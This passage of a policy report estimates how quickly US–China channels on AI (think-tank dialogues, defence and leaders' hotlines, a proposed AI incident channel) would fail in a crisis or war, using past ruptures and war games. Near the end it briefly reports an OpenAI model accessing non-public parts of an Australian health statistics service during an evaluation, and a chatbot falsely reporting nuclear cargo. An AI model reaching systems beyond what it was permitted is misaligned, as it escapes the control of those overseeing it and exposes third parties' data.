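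If the meeting is in a neutral country, nobody needs a visa from the enemy, and people can leave their phones behind and talk on a walk. The Chinese participants still have to get out of China, however, and both sides have to accept the host as neutral enough. Canada was a third country when its police arrested the Huawei executive. Chinese officials who remember that might refuse to send an AI specialist to any close American ally, which could rule out Munich and London.

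### Why money usually runs out later

Permission and travel last only as long as somebody keeps approving them. But once a foundation has paid a grant, the money stays in the recipient's account until the recipient spends it or, unusually, the foundation asks for it back.

Suppose a dialogue has $400,000 in the bank when fighting starts. Staff cost $15,000 a month and each meeting costs $160,000. With two meetings a year, the money would last a little under ten months. If a travel ban stopped the meetings, the money would pay the staff for more than two years, and the organisers could spend that time keeping in touch and planning for when people could meet again.

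A dialogue whose grant was about to expire would be in a much weaker position. The donor could simply let the grant lapse, and would have an obvious reason to, since few foundations want press coverage of them funding meetings with the enemy. Institutions can react to this kind of pressure very quickly. MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a Moscow university it had helped create, on 25 February 2022, one day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some donors might instead give more, because an AI accident would be more dangerous during a war. They would probably be people who already cared about the subject and didn't depend on public goodwill, so a dialogue funded by one rich donor who resisted pressure might last longer than one funded by ten cautious donors.

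Government grants can take a long time to restore. Washington closed several programmes that funded Americans' study in China, including Fulbright fellowships, and USCET found that they were still closed or suspended in March 2026, at least for use in China. Many students were reluctant to take Chinese money instead. Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year were studying there, compared with about 11,000 in 2019, and the working group expects a critical shortage of experienced specialists within a decade. A long war could similarly leave the dialogues without people as well as money.

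Spending foreign money inside China also requires permission. Under a law in force since January 2017, an overseas non-governmental organisation must either register an office with the Chinese police or have a Chinese partner file for a temporary activity. By 2020, 554 organisations had registered and there had been 2,895 filings for temporary activities, according to HRIC. The police can cancel a registration on security grounds, which could leave an American foundation with no legal way to pay for a meeting in Beijing. The law would not stop it from paying for a meeting in Singapore, but the Chinese guests would have to be free to go.

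### Sanctions and damaged cables

Sanctions would mainly cut off money sooner. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments agreed to cut some Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system, and the cut took effect two weeks later. The emergency law behind most American sanctions exempts personal communications, published information and ordinary travel, so an American could usually still email a professor at a sanctioned university. Paying the professor's air fare, or organising a conference together, might require a licence. If Congress declared war, which it last did in 1942, a much older law would require a licence even for messages to people in China. China can also make contact illegal, so a think tank it sanctioned would lose its Chinese partners even if it still had money. In April 2023 it barred Chinese institutions from working with the Hudson Institute,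 an American think tank, two days after Taiwan's president met the Speaker of the House in California. Chinese courts are increasingly enforcing such measures, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

Damage to undersea cables would probably do little to change the order in which channels fail. An earthquake off southern Taiwan cut nine cables in December 2006 and badly slowed China's links to the rest of the world. Repairs took about seven weeks, but operators restored much of the traffic sooner by rerouting it. Deliberate attacks could be worse, because repair crews might not dare to enter the area, but an email needs far less capacity than a video call and can travel overland through other countries. Blocked services are a more likely problem. Russia blocked Facebook eight days after invading Ukraine, and China already blocks many American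 services. Colleagues who still had permission to talk would have a better chance of staying in touch if they had agreed in advance on two or three ways to reach each other.

### Estimated delays

The estimates below cover private meetings and contacts. They count from the first day of a crisis or of fighting, and each column assumes the conflict reached that level with little warning. "Evidence" means a dated case supports the estimate, though most of these cases involved other countries. Every estimate for a sustained war is a judgement.

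| What would be lost | Crisis without fighting | Limited fighting | Sustained war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese permission to take part | One to two weeks for public events (evidence: Tokyo–Beijing Forum, 2025); longer for private ones (judgement) | Days (judgement) | Hours to days (judgement) |
| Permission from American employers and agencies | Weeks to months, if at all (judgement) | Days to weeks (judgement) | Days (judgement) |
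| Willingness to enter the other country | One to two weeks (evidence: Kovrig's arrest, 2018; Japan travel warning, 2025) | Days (judgement) | Hours (judgement) |
| Direct flights | Weeks, and only in part (evidence: Japan routes, 2025) | Hours to days (evidence: Russia, 2022) | Hours (judgement) |
| Travel to neutral countries | Probably not lost (judgement) | Weeks (judgement) | Days to weeks (judgement) |
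| Payments between the two countries | Probably not lost (judgement) | Two to three weeks (evidence: Russian banks, 2022) | Days (judgement) |
| Grants awaiting renewal | Months (judgement) | Weeks to months (judgement) | Weeks (judgement) |
| Grants already paid | Not lost until spent (judgement) | Months (judgement) | Months, or over a year without meetings (judgement) |
| Email and calls | Probably not lost (judgement) | Days to weeks, and only in part (evidence: cable damage, 2006; blocked services, 2022) | Days, and only in part (judgement) |

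## What earlier crises and wars cut first

Governments usually announce when they suspend official talks, so official channels are better documented than private ones. Since 1999, China or the United States has cut official contact over at least five disputes. In four of these, contact between defence officials stopped, often within three days, while diplomats usually kept talking. The two countries weren't fighting in any of these cases. The nearest evidence from wars comes from India and Pakistan in 2025 and the United States and Russia since 2022, where a few military lines stayed open after most other contact had stopped.

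### Five ruptures since 1999

| Dispute | Who cut contact, and how soon | What stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | China, after two days | High-level military exchanges; arms control and human rights talks | Embassy contact; a visit about air traffic control | Defence talks after 8 months, arms control after 14, human rights after 29 |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | The United States, after about a month | Most military visits; senior defence talks | Negotiations over the crew; maritime safety meetings | Senior defence talks after 20 months |
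| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China, three days after Pelosi landed | Three military and five civilian items | Foreign ministers' meetings; financial regulation | After 3 to 25 months, where dates are known |
| Balloon, February 2023 | The United States, a day after disclosing the balloon; China, on the day of the shooting-down | The secretary of state's trip to Beijing; calls between defence chiefs | Foreign ministers' contact | The trip after 4 months, defence chiefs' calls after 14 |
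| Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China, within weeks of further sales | Nuclear arms control talks | Military talks | No new round known by the Shenzhen summit, 28 months later |

After the bombing of its embassy in 1999, China suspended some contacts with the United States but kept the ones it needed. On 10 May, two days after the bombing, a spokesman announced that China was suspending high-level military exchanges and its human rights dialogue and postponing arms control talks, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. By then protesters had trapped the American ambassador, James Sasser, inside the US embassy in Beijing (RFE/RL, 1999), but China's foreign minister still delivered a protest and four demands to him that day. An American envoy brought the results of the US investigation to Beijing in June, and in July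 the two governments settled compensation for the casualties. China wanted an apology and payment, and it could not have negotiated either without American diplomats.

Some military contact also continued. A Chinese delegation that included military officers was in the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress (Kan 2014). The delegation visited Edwards Air Force Base in California eight days after Beijing announced the suspension. The announcement covered only high-level exchanges, and few people outside the two governments would have noticed a group of air traffic specialists.

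Washington made most of the cuts to military contact in 2001. A Pentagon memo of 30 April outlined a suspension of all contact with the Chinese military, but the White House objected. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then approved contacts case by case and ruled out ship visits and social events. Maritime safety talks took place at the special meeting on Guam that September and in a working group in Beijing in December, a year before the senior defence talks resumed.

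Both governments interrupted contact during the balloon dispute. Washington postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing on 3 February 2023, and China refused a call between the two countries' defence chiefs the next day. Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later and visited Beijing in June, but the defence chiefs did not speak until April 2024.

China's suspension of arms control talks in July 2024 is harder to tie to a single event. Its spokesman said Beijing would "hold off discussion" on a new round because of repeated American arms sales to Taiwan (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The two sides had met only once in the current series, on 6 November 2023 (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024), in their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review,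 *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). Kulacki (*China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, 2024) doubts that arms sales were the only reason and points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. If he is right, China gave up talks it already considered to be of little value.

Kan lists earlier Chinese suspensions of military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. The 2010 suspension also disrupted the Sanya Initiative, a private channel between retired American and Chinese generals and admirals. In May 2010, its American leader, Bill Owens, said the suspensions had postponed the group's next meeting, which took place that October. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the later ruptures, but retired officers may be too close to the armed forces to count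 on being able to keep meeting. That matters for the proposal in the Quincy Institute's *The Worsening Taiwan Embroglio* that trusted retired officials from both countries run a regular private channel for use in a crisis.

### The list of August 2022

Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan on 4 August, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the eight measures on 5 August. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) gives no dates for restoring anything, so the last column relies on later announcements.

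| Item | China's word | What it involved | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talk | Cancelled | A call between regional military commanders | September 2024 |
| Defence policy coordination talks | Cancelled | Working talks between defence officials | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | Reviews of encounters between ships and aircraft | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | China taking back citizens whom Washington wanted to deport | A charter flight in mid-2024 |
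| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Sharing evidence for prosecutions | No clear date |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Police cooperation | No clear date |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Mainly chemicals used to make fentanyl | Working group in January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Meetings between climate envoys | November 2022 |

The difference between "cancelled" and "suspended" may be deliberate. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) translates the Chinese text as saying that China cancelled a phone call, a working meeting and a meeting of the maritime mechanism. On that reading, China called off three events but left the underlying arrangements in place, so it could resume them later without reversing a decision. The ministry's English version uses the plural "meetings",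 which sounds broader. The choice of verb made little difference in practice, since the military talks resumed after 17 to 25 months and the climate talks after just over three.

Beijing also gave up little by cancelling the commanders' call, since American and Chinese theatre commanders reportedly first held such a call in 2024.

The United States had asked for most of the civilian items. American officials wanted help with fentanyl and deportations, and the Biden administration had made climate a priority. Stopping this work hurt the United States sooner than it hurt China, although both countries would suffer from a warmer climate.

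China's decision to cancel the maritime meetings is more puzzling, because its ships and aircraft were most likely to collide with American ones that week. China Daily reported that China's Defence Ministry called the measures a "necessary warning", so at least one part of the government was openly using the military talks as a signal. Kurt Campbell, a former Pentagon official, had described this practice in 2005, in work that Kan cites.

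China left trade and finance off the list. On 26 August, three weeks after the announcement, Chinese and American regulators signed an agreement letting American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without the agreement, those companies risked losing their listings. Blinken and Wang Yi met in September, and Biden and Xi met in Bali in November.

The 2026 AI dialogue belongs to the kind of economic talks that China spared, which is a mildly good sign for it. But American officials have talked about it more than Chinese officials have, which makes it look like something Washington wants, as climate talks did in 2022.

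### India and Pakistan over four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan cut most of their ties two weeks before they fought. Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and within a day expelled Pakistani military attachés, closed the main land crossing and suspended a treaty on shared rivers. Pakistan then closed its airspace to Indian airlines and stopped trade. Neither cut the hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations, who normally use it every week. The two officers reportedly spoke on 29 April about shooting across the line that divides Kashmir.

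India attacked Pakistan on 7 May 2025. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the next four days as the worst direct violence between the two countries since 1999. India's operations chief, Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain India's reasons, and that Pakistan had brusquely refused to talk.

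The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani militaries worked on the fourth day of fighting. Pakistan asked for contact early on 10 May, after Indian attacks on its air bases, according to the Indian Army briefing in Open's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra* (2025). Indian government sources told NDTV that Washington had "practically ordered" Pakistan to use the hotline, and that Pakistan's operations chief, Kashif Abdullah, called his Indian counterpart, Ghai, that afternoon. Pakistan's army denied asking for a ceasefire, so it is still disputed which side wanted the call more. The two sides agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time, but within hours people in Kashmir heard explosions and India alleged violations, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

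Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025) reports that the two officers spoke again on 12 May and planned to talk again within 48 hours. The line had not made either side trust the other. An official involved in the diplomacy said Pakistan had received American "assurances" that India would keep to the deal, according to Egypt Independent (2025).

This shows that a military hotline can survive several days of missile attacks between nuclear-armed states, but it may be less useful for warnings. India and Pakistan used the hotline to arrange a ceasefire once both were ready for one. By Ghai's account, though, Pakistan wouldn't listen to an explanation on the first day, which is when an AI accident would probably need explaining.

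The same two countries also had a real accident on 9 March 2022, when an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed, causing no deaths. India admitted two days later that a technical malfunction had caused the launch, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it. The two countries were at peace and had a working hotline. Indian officials may have needed time to find out what had happened, or may have been embarrassed. Either could also delay a warning about an AI system.

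### American and Russian lines since February 2022

The United States has armed Ukraine for years against Russia, a nuclear power, without fighting Russia itself. Broad US–Russian discussions of nuclear risk stopped almost at once after the 2022 invasion. The strategic stability dialogue, in which officials discussed arms control and ways to avoid nuclear war, last met in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington halted it after Russia invaded the next month.

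The Biden administration later tried to keep arms control separate from the war, according to bne IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. Russia refused, so each government had now refused talks on avoiding nuclear war because of the other's actions in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in January 2024 that there was no basis for such talks during an American "hybrid war". Pranay Vaddi of the US National Security Council said Moscow had not made a counterproposal.

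The channels set up under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down more slowly. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2022, the day before it was due to convene in Cairo. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would respect the central limits, so the commitment outlasted the channels for checking it. Moniz, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed that promise but called inspections and data exchanges critical.

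Notices of missile launches continued. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. In March 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister said that all notifications would stop, but a day later Moscow clarified that it would still send launch notices. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and, by its own account, notified Washington half an hour beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction centres. American officials confirmed receiving a short warning. Although the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia did not want American officers to mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

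About a week after the invasion, US European Command and Russia's Defence Ministry also set up a deconfliction line to keep American and Russian forces from clashing by accident. Staff tested it daily. That November, Reuters reported that the Americans had used it for only one real call, about Russian operations near important Ukrainian infrastructure, and that neither side had used it when a stray missile killed two people in Poland. The line worked, but officials evidently had other ways to talk, or saw no need to.

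One of those other ways was a direct call. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke the next day. China, which was not at war, had refused a similar call over the balloon less than six weeks earlier. The Russian and American militaries had decades of practice with such calls, and Russia may have wanted to tell the Americans directly to keep their drones away.

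The wider US–Russia military dialogue took much longer to return. According to *Russia, US reestablish military dialogue*, US European Command said the dialogue was suspended in late 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, and announced its revival in early 2026 while peace talks continued.

### War games in which the message always arrives

War games could supply some of the missing evidence, because a designer can cut a phone line in one run and leave it working in the next. None of the best-known published games of a Taiwan conflict measured the effect of cutting one.

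*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wargamed a Chinese invasion set in 2028 fifteen times. Its 85 participants played Chinese, American and Japanese commanders. Each turn covered three and a half days, after which a team could send the other side a note explaining its position and offering a ceasefire. Ten games ended in a ceasefire of some kind, and three ended in a nuclear exchange with millions of casualties.

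In the games, every note arrived, and the players could assume it came from the enemy's command. The organisers, who stood in for the two countries' leaders, also approved every ceasefire the teams recommended, though real leaders might refuse. Cancian et al. conclude that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear threats in dissuading China from using nuclear weapons, which is a reason to want a working line. But their games can't show how much worse the results would have been without one.

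Other CSIS games had different purposes:

- CSIS's *Shadow Risk* describes 20 simulations from 2021 of a standoff over Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast. The researchers varied whether American players had long-term or only short-term military options. They recommended more crisis channels and regular practice in using them, but did not test whether channels changed the outcome.
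- CSIS's *Lights Out?* reports on 26 games of a Chinese blockade. In five of them the players could escalate or negotiate as they liked. They often made small escalations to send a signal and the other side answered with its own, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). The two navies exchanged fire in all five.

Most players in the blockade games seemed reluctant to escalate but ended up shooting anyway, which suggests that relying on actions to convey intentions is risky. A clearer message might have helped, or the players might have ignored it.

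A congressional committee's exercise, described in an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star, lasted one evening and had no comparison group. The published findings of CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, and the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* mainly concern weapons and escalation. The Brookings–Tsinghua games are more relevant because they begin with an AI error, but the teams have not published the number of runs or a count of the outcomes. A better test would give twenty pairs of teams the same AI accident and let only half of them send an explanation.

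### Cheap to cut, or too useful to lose

These cases support two explanations of which channels governments cut. One is that they cut talks to show anger without giving up much. The other is that they keep any line that protects both sides from disaster.

Beijing mostly decided which contacts with Washington to cut by how much it needed them. It cancelled meetings it could do without and kept embassy contacts and financial talks. It also preferred to cut things that Washington valued.

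The survival explanation fits India's hotline with Pakistan and Russia's launch notices. It fits less well with China's decision to cancel the maritime safety talks, or with the US–Russian strategic stability dialogue, which dealt with the risk of nuclear war. One reason may be that the two sides disagree about what protects them. Campbell, quoted by Kan, wrote in 2014 that China deters others by creating uncertainty, so that less contact with its forces has "greater ... deterrent value". If Chinese officers think that way, they may see safety talks as helping American ships and aircraft keep operating near China's coast.

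The form of contact probably matters too. Officials have to decide to hold each meeting, and in a crisis, agreeing to meet looks like a concession. A duty officer sends launch notices under a standing rule, so they continue unless someone decides to stop them. This may be why Russia kept sending the notices while refusing to discuss nuclear risks with the United States. The US–China incident channel would have a better chance of surviving if staff were already exchanging routine messages when a war began.

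This evidence comes from a few cases, most of them short or without direct fighting. The only war between American and Chinese forces was in Korea. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if American troops crossed into North Korea. The warning reached Washington, where officials largely dismissed it as a bluff. Truce talks began in July 1951, and the two sides fought and negotiated for another two years. Both countries now have nuclear weapons and far better communications, so Korea is a poor guide to how long a channel would last, but it does show that officials can receive an accurate warning in time and still not believe it.

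No AI channel has been tested in a war, and the launch notices may be too hopeful a comparison. American satellites would have seen the missile rising towards Dnipro without a notice from Russia, so Russia gave away very little by sending one. But a country that warned its enemy about a runaway AI agent would reveal a failure the enemy might not have noticed.

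## The channels ranked from most to least fragile

No past war shows how long a US–China channel on AI would last, so any ranking depends on judgement. The rule below makes each judgement visible, so a reader who thinks Chinese permission would last a month instead of a few days can change that estimate and see which channels change rank.

### The rule

For each channel, each of the six dependencies is marked as indispensable (the channel stops without it), replaceable (something else can substitute for it), or not needed (the channel never uses it). A channel's expected life is the shortest life among its indispensable dependencies, because losing any one of them stops the channel. For example, a channel that can't run without both permission and money lasts five days if permission lasts five days and money lasts six months.

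Where two things can stand in for each other, the pair lasts as long as the longer-lived of the two. For a dialogue that can meet either in person or by video, the rule is:

life = the smallest of permission, money, legal room, trusted individuals and (the larger of travel and communications)

A dependency counts as replaceable only if the channel, or the larger forum it belongs to, has already used the substitute, because almost any dependency could be replaced in theory. Legal room is exempt from this test for governments, because they can exempt their own officials from their own rules.

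A hotline doesn't count as failed after one unanswered call, because a duty officer could answer the next one, but a meeting series that loses its approval counts as stopped until somebody approves it again. This convention favours the hotlines, and one of the tests below reverses it.

| Channel | Indispensable | Replaceable | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Permission, money, communications, trusted individuals | Legal room | Travel |
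| 2026 AI dialogue | Permission, money | Travel or communications, legal room, trusted individuals | None |
| Other think-tank dialogues | Permission, travel, money, legal room | Communications, trusted individuals | None |
| IDAIS | Permission, travel, money, legal room, trusted individuals | Communications | None |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Permission, money, legal room, trusted individuals | Travel or communications | None |
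| Shared international assessments | Permission, money, legal room, communications | Travel, trusted individuals | None |
| Defence lines (telephone link) | Permission, money, communications | Legal room, trusted individuals | Travel |
| Leaders' hotline | Permission, money, communications | Legal room, trusted individuals | Travel |
| Published papers and open models | Permission to publish, legal room | Money, communications | Travel, trusted individuals |

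For the incident channel, "trusted individuals" means named staff at each end. Almost every channel needs money, but money never determines a channel's rank because government budgets and grants already paid last for months.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, with and without video

The table below applies the rule to this dialogue during limited fighting, using the delays estimated earlier for private contacts. The figure for trusted individuals is a new guess, based on the assumption that people who have known each other for years would not stop trusting each other within weeks.

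| Dependency | Meetings in person only | With video | Life in limited fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese permission | Indispensable | Indispensable | Days |
| American permission | Replaceable | Replaceable | Days to weeks |
| Travel to a neutral country | Indispensable | Replaceable | Weeks |
| Communications | Replaceable | Replaceable | Days to weeks, and only in part |
| Legal room | Indispensable | Indispensable | Two to three weeks for payments; longer for calls |
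| Money | Indispensable | Indispensable | Months |
| Trusted individuals | Indispensable | Indispensable | Months |

American permission is replaceable because a retired general with a security clearance could drop out while others carried on.

The dialogue would last a few days in a war, whether the teams meet in person or by video, because the Tsinghua members need Chinese permission for calls as well as trips. Of the things the dialogue can't do without, that permission would be lost first.

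Video would help if Beijing wanted to keep a deniable line open and let its scholars take part throughout the fighting. In-person meetings would stop after two or three weeks, when payments or travel failed, but with video the teams could continue until travel and communications had both failed, which might take months. The pandemic was similar, because travel stopped while the scholars still had permission to take part.

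In a crisis without fighting, permission for private talks would probably hold, as it did in 2022 and 2023. In a sustained war, that permission would end within hours or days, even if the participants could still meet by video.

The teams have usually met about twice a year, so if permission ended on the fifth day, outsiders might see no sign of it until a missed meeting months later. The estimates therefore refer to when an attempt to meet or call would fail.

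### Why the odds can't simply be multiplied

One could instead estimate a channel's chance of survival by multiplying the chances that each of its dependencies survives. Suppose, for illustration, that permission has a 0.5 chance of lasting through a conflict, travel 0.6 and money 0.9. If the three were independent, the channel's chance would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Permission, travel and money are not independent, because the same events threaten all three. Suppose that in 100 wars, permission survives in 50, travel in 60 and money in 90. A government that still approves meetings with the enemy is unlikely to have closed every route out of the country. If travel and money both survive in all 50 wars where permission does, the channel's chance of surviving is 0.5. It can't be higher, because the channel needs permission. It could be lower than 0.27, the chance if the three were independent,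 but only if travel or money tended to fail in the wars where permission held, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

Backup channels add less protection when a single event can end them all. Suppose three channels each have a 0.5 chance of surviving. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If they could fail only together, through a single order from Beijing, the chance would be 0.5. Nine channels therefore provide much less protection than nine independent ones would, especially when the same few scientists take part in several of them.

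The shortest-life rule also slightly overestimates how long a channel will last when two of its dependencies have similar average lives. Suppose each is equally likely to last 2 days or 12 days, so the rule gives the channel 7 days. If they fail independently, both last 12 days only a quarter of the time, and the channel lasts 4.5 days on average. The ranking uses ranges as broad as "days" and "weeks", so an error of that size would rarely change a channel's rank.

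### The ranking

The table is this report's own estimate for December 2026. It ranks the channels by how fragile they would be in limited fighting. Ties are broken by fragility in a sustained war, then in a crisis without fighting. The confidence mark applies to a channel's place in the ranking.

| Place | Channel | Crisis without fighting | Limited fighting | Sustained war | Fails first | Confidence | Usefulness in war |
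|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident channel | Not known to work yet | Not known to work yet | Not known to work yet | Trusted individuals | Medium | None without staff; high with them |
| 2 | 2026 AI dialogue | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Hours | Permission | Medium | Low |
| 3 | Other think-tank dialogues | One to two weeks | Days | Hours | Travel | Low | Low |
| 4 | IDAIS | One to two weeks | Days | Hours to days | Permission | Medium | Low |
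| 5 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Survives | Days | Hours to days | Permission | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Shared international assessments | Survives | Weeks | Days to weeks | Permission | Low | Low |
| 7 | Defence lines | Survives, with silences | Survives, with silences | Weeks to months | Permission | Low | Medium |
| 8 | Leaders' hotline | Survives, with silences | Survives, with silences | Months | Permission | Low | High, if both presidents take the call |
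| 9 | Published papers and open models | Survives | Survives | A year or more, with less new work | Permission to publish | High | Low |

The incident channel is the most fragile because neither government has said who would answer it. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the channel in late September as still a concept, and that China had not clearly accepted responsibility for its end. This ranking is wrong if the governments have since staffed the channel without announcing it.

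The 2026 AI dialogue would probably outlast the public conferences in a crisis, because China did not suspend economic talks in 2022. In a war, being based in the Treasury would make the dialogue more vulnerable, and either president could end it with a single statement.

Most of the other think-tank dialogues with a known location meet in mainland China, where few Americans would go during fighting. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a similar private effort on loss of control, with groundwork in Shanghai and Beijing and a Shanghai conference as the next opportunity. Confidence is low because the row covers very different groups, and at least one of them has met by video.

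IDAIS has always met in person, and it publishes the names of its signatories, which makes its meetings conspicuous and tempting to cancel, like those of the Tokyo–Beijing Forum. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue needs the same kind of Chinese permission and would lose it about as fast in a war. But it works in private and kept going through the ruptures of 2022 and 2023, so it ranks one place above IDAIS in durability.

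The shared international assessments involve no bilateral meeting that could be cancelled. Chinese contributors could keep commenting on drafts for a few weeks before they were told to stop or decided that stopping was wiser. The assessments would still be published even without their comments.

The defence lines rank among the less fragile channels because armed forces keep their command posts staffed, and because India and Pakistan used a similar line on the fourth day of fighting. This ranking covers only the telephone link, since the maritime safety meetings would stop within days. The leaders' hotline ranks one place safer because only the two presidents can decide to close it, and they would probably need it to end the war. Confidence in both rankings is low because no hotline between two nuclear powers has been tested by a long war between them.

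Papers and open models come last because governments could stop new work from appearing but can't recall what people have downloaded.

The Lima statement is not ranked here because it is a commitment rather than a channel. It would probably hold through a crisis and limited fighting, but in a sustained war either government could undo it within weeks by quietly delegating decisions to software. Confidence in that estimate is low.

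### A cargo ship and a chatbot

A channel's place in this ranking is little guide to whether a government would want it in an emergency. Wang relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know about the matter.

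If nobody had reread the report, Washington would have had perhaps a few hours to ask Beijing what the ship was carrying. Only the leaders' hotline or a staffed incident channel could have delivered the question in time.

A paper on how chatbots invent evidence, though, might have made the analyst more careful in the first place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri points out that an alert works only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Some of the most fragile channels could therefore be most useful before a war. If the 2026 AI dialogue led both countries to test their models better, the benefit would last after the talks stopped.

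### How far the order depends on its assumptions

Four changes to the assumptions move a channel by three places or more. The table takes them one at a time.

| Change | Channel | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent civilian staff at both ends | Incident channel | 1 | 6 |
| Permanent military staff at both ends | Incident channel | 1 | 6 or 7, level with the defence lines |
| Leaders exempt it from retaliation in advance | 2026 AI dialogue | 2 | 5 |
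| One refused call counts as failure | Defence lines | 7 | 2 |
| One refused call counts as failure | Leaders' hotline | 8 | 4 |

Staffing makes the largest difference for the least money. If each end had a staffed desk and the line were tested every day, the incident channel would no longer depend on somebody arranging contact in the middle of a war. The most likely cause of failure would then be staff losing permission to use the line, and a standing order can protect that permission for a while, as Russia's launch notices suggest. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges and formal provisions for renewing the channel. The exchanges could cover incidents like one in June 2026, when one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. A note about an incident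 like that would let the staff practise without giving away a secret.

Hiring the staff may be easier than deciding which agency they work for. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists agencies from the Treasury to the National Security Agency that each have some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for talking with China about reducing risk. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. Xiao suggests starting smaller, by designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. That would probably move the incident channel only to about fifth place, because a named official without a standing order would still need permission to reply.

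Having the military host the channel would help in a long war, when command posts are more likely to stay staffed, but hurt in a crisis, when China tends to cut defence contact first. The ranking is based on limited fighting, where these effects roughly cancel out, so the military and civilian versions rank about equally. Civilian hosts are the better choice for a reader worried mostly about crises.

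An exemption would be a promise by both presidents not to suspend a particular channel over an unrelated dispute. The closest thing so far is a remark by Bessent, who said, according to AsiaOne, that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. He was referring to commercial and technological rivalry, and to a commitment rather than a channel.

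Such a promise might not hold. When the Biden administration tried to keep arms control separate from the war in Ukraine, Russia refused. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to say what had been intentional. An exemption would at least be easier to check, since both sides would know whether a meeting had taken place. It might keep the AI dialogue going through days or weeks of limited fighting, mostly by making a suspension embarrassing. It would probably make no difference in a sustained war, and it would not help the incident channel until the governments had staffed it.

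Counting a single refused call as failure changes the order most. China refused a call between defence chiefs on the day the US shot down the Chinese balloon, and Pakistan would not listen to India on the first day of fighting. By that definition, the defence lines fail within hours, and only the incident channel is more fragile. This matters for AI accidents, because a warning is most useful on the first day. But a line that goes unanswered for three days and then works can still help end a war, so this ranking does not count a single refused call as failure.

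More optimistic assumptions about Chinese permission would also change the middle of the ranking. If Beijing left private talks alone for the first month of limited fighting, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would be about as durable as the shared assessments, because it can switch to video. IDAIS would gain less, since it would still need people to travel.

### Published views on which channels last

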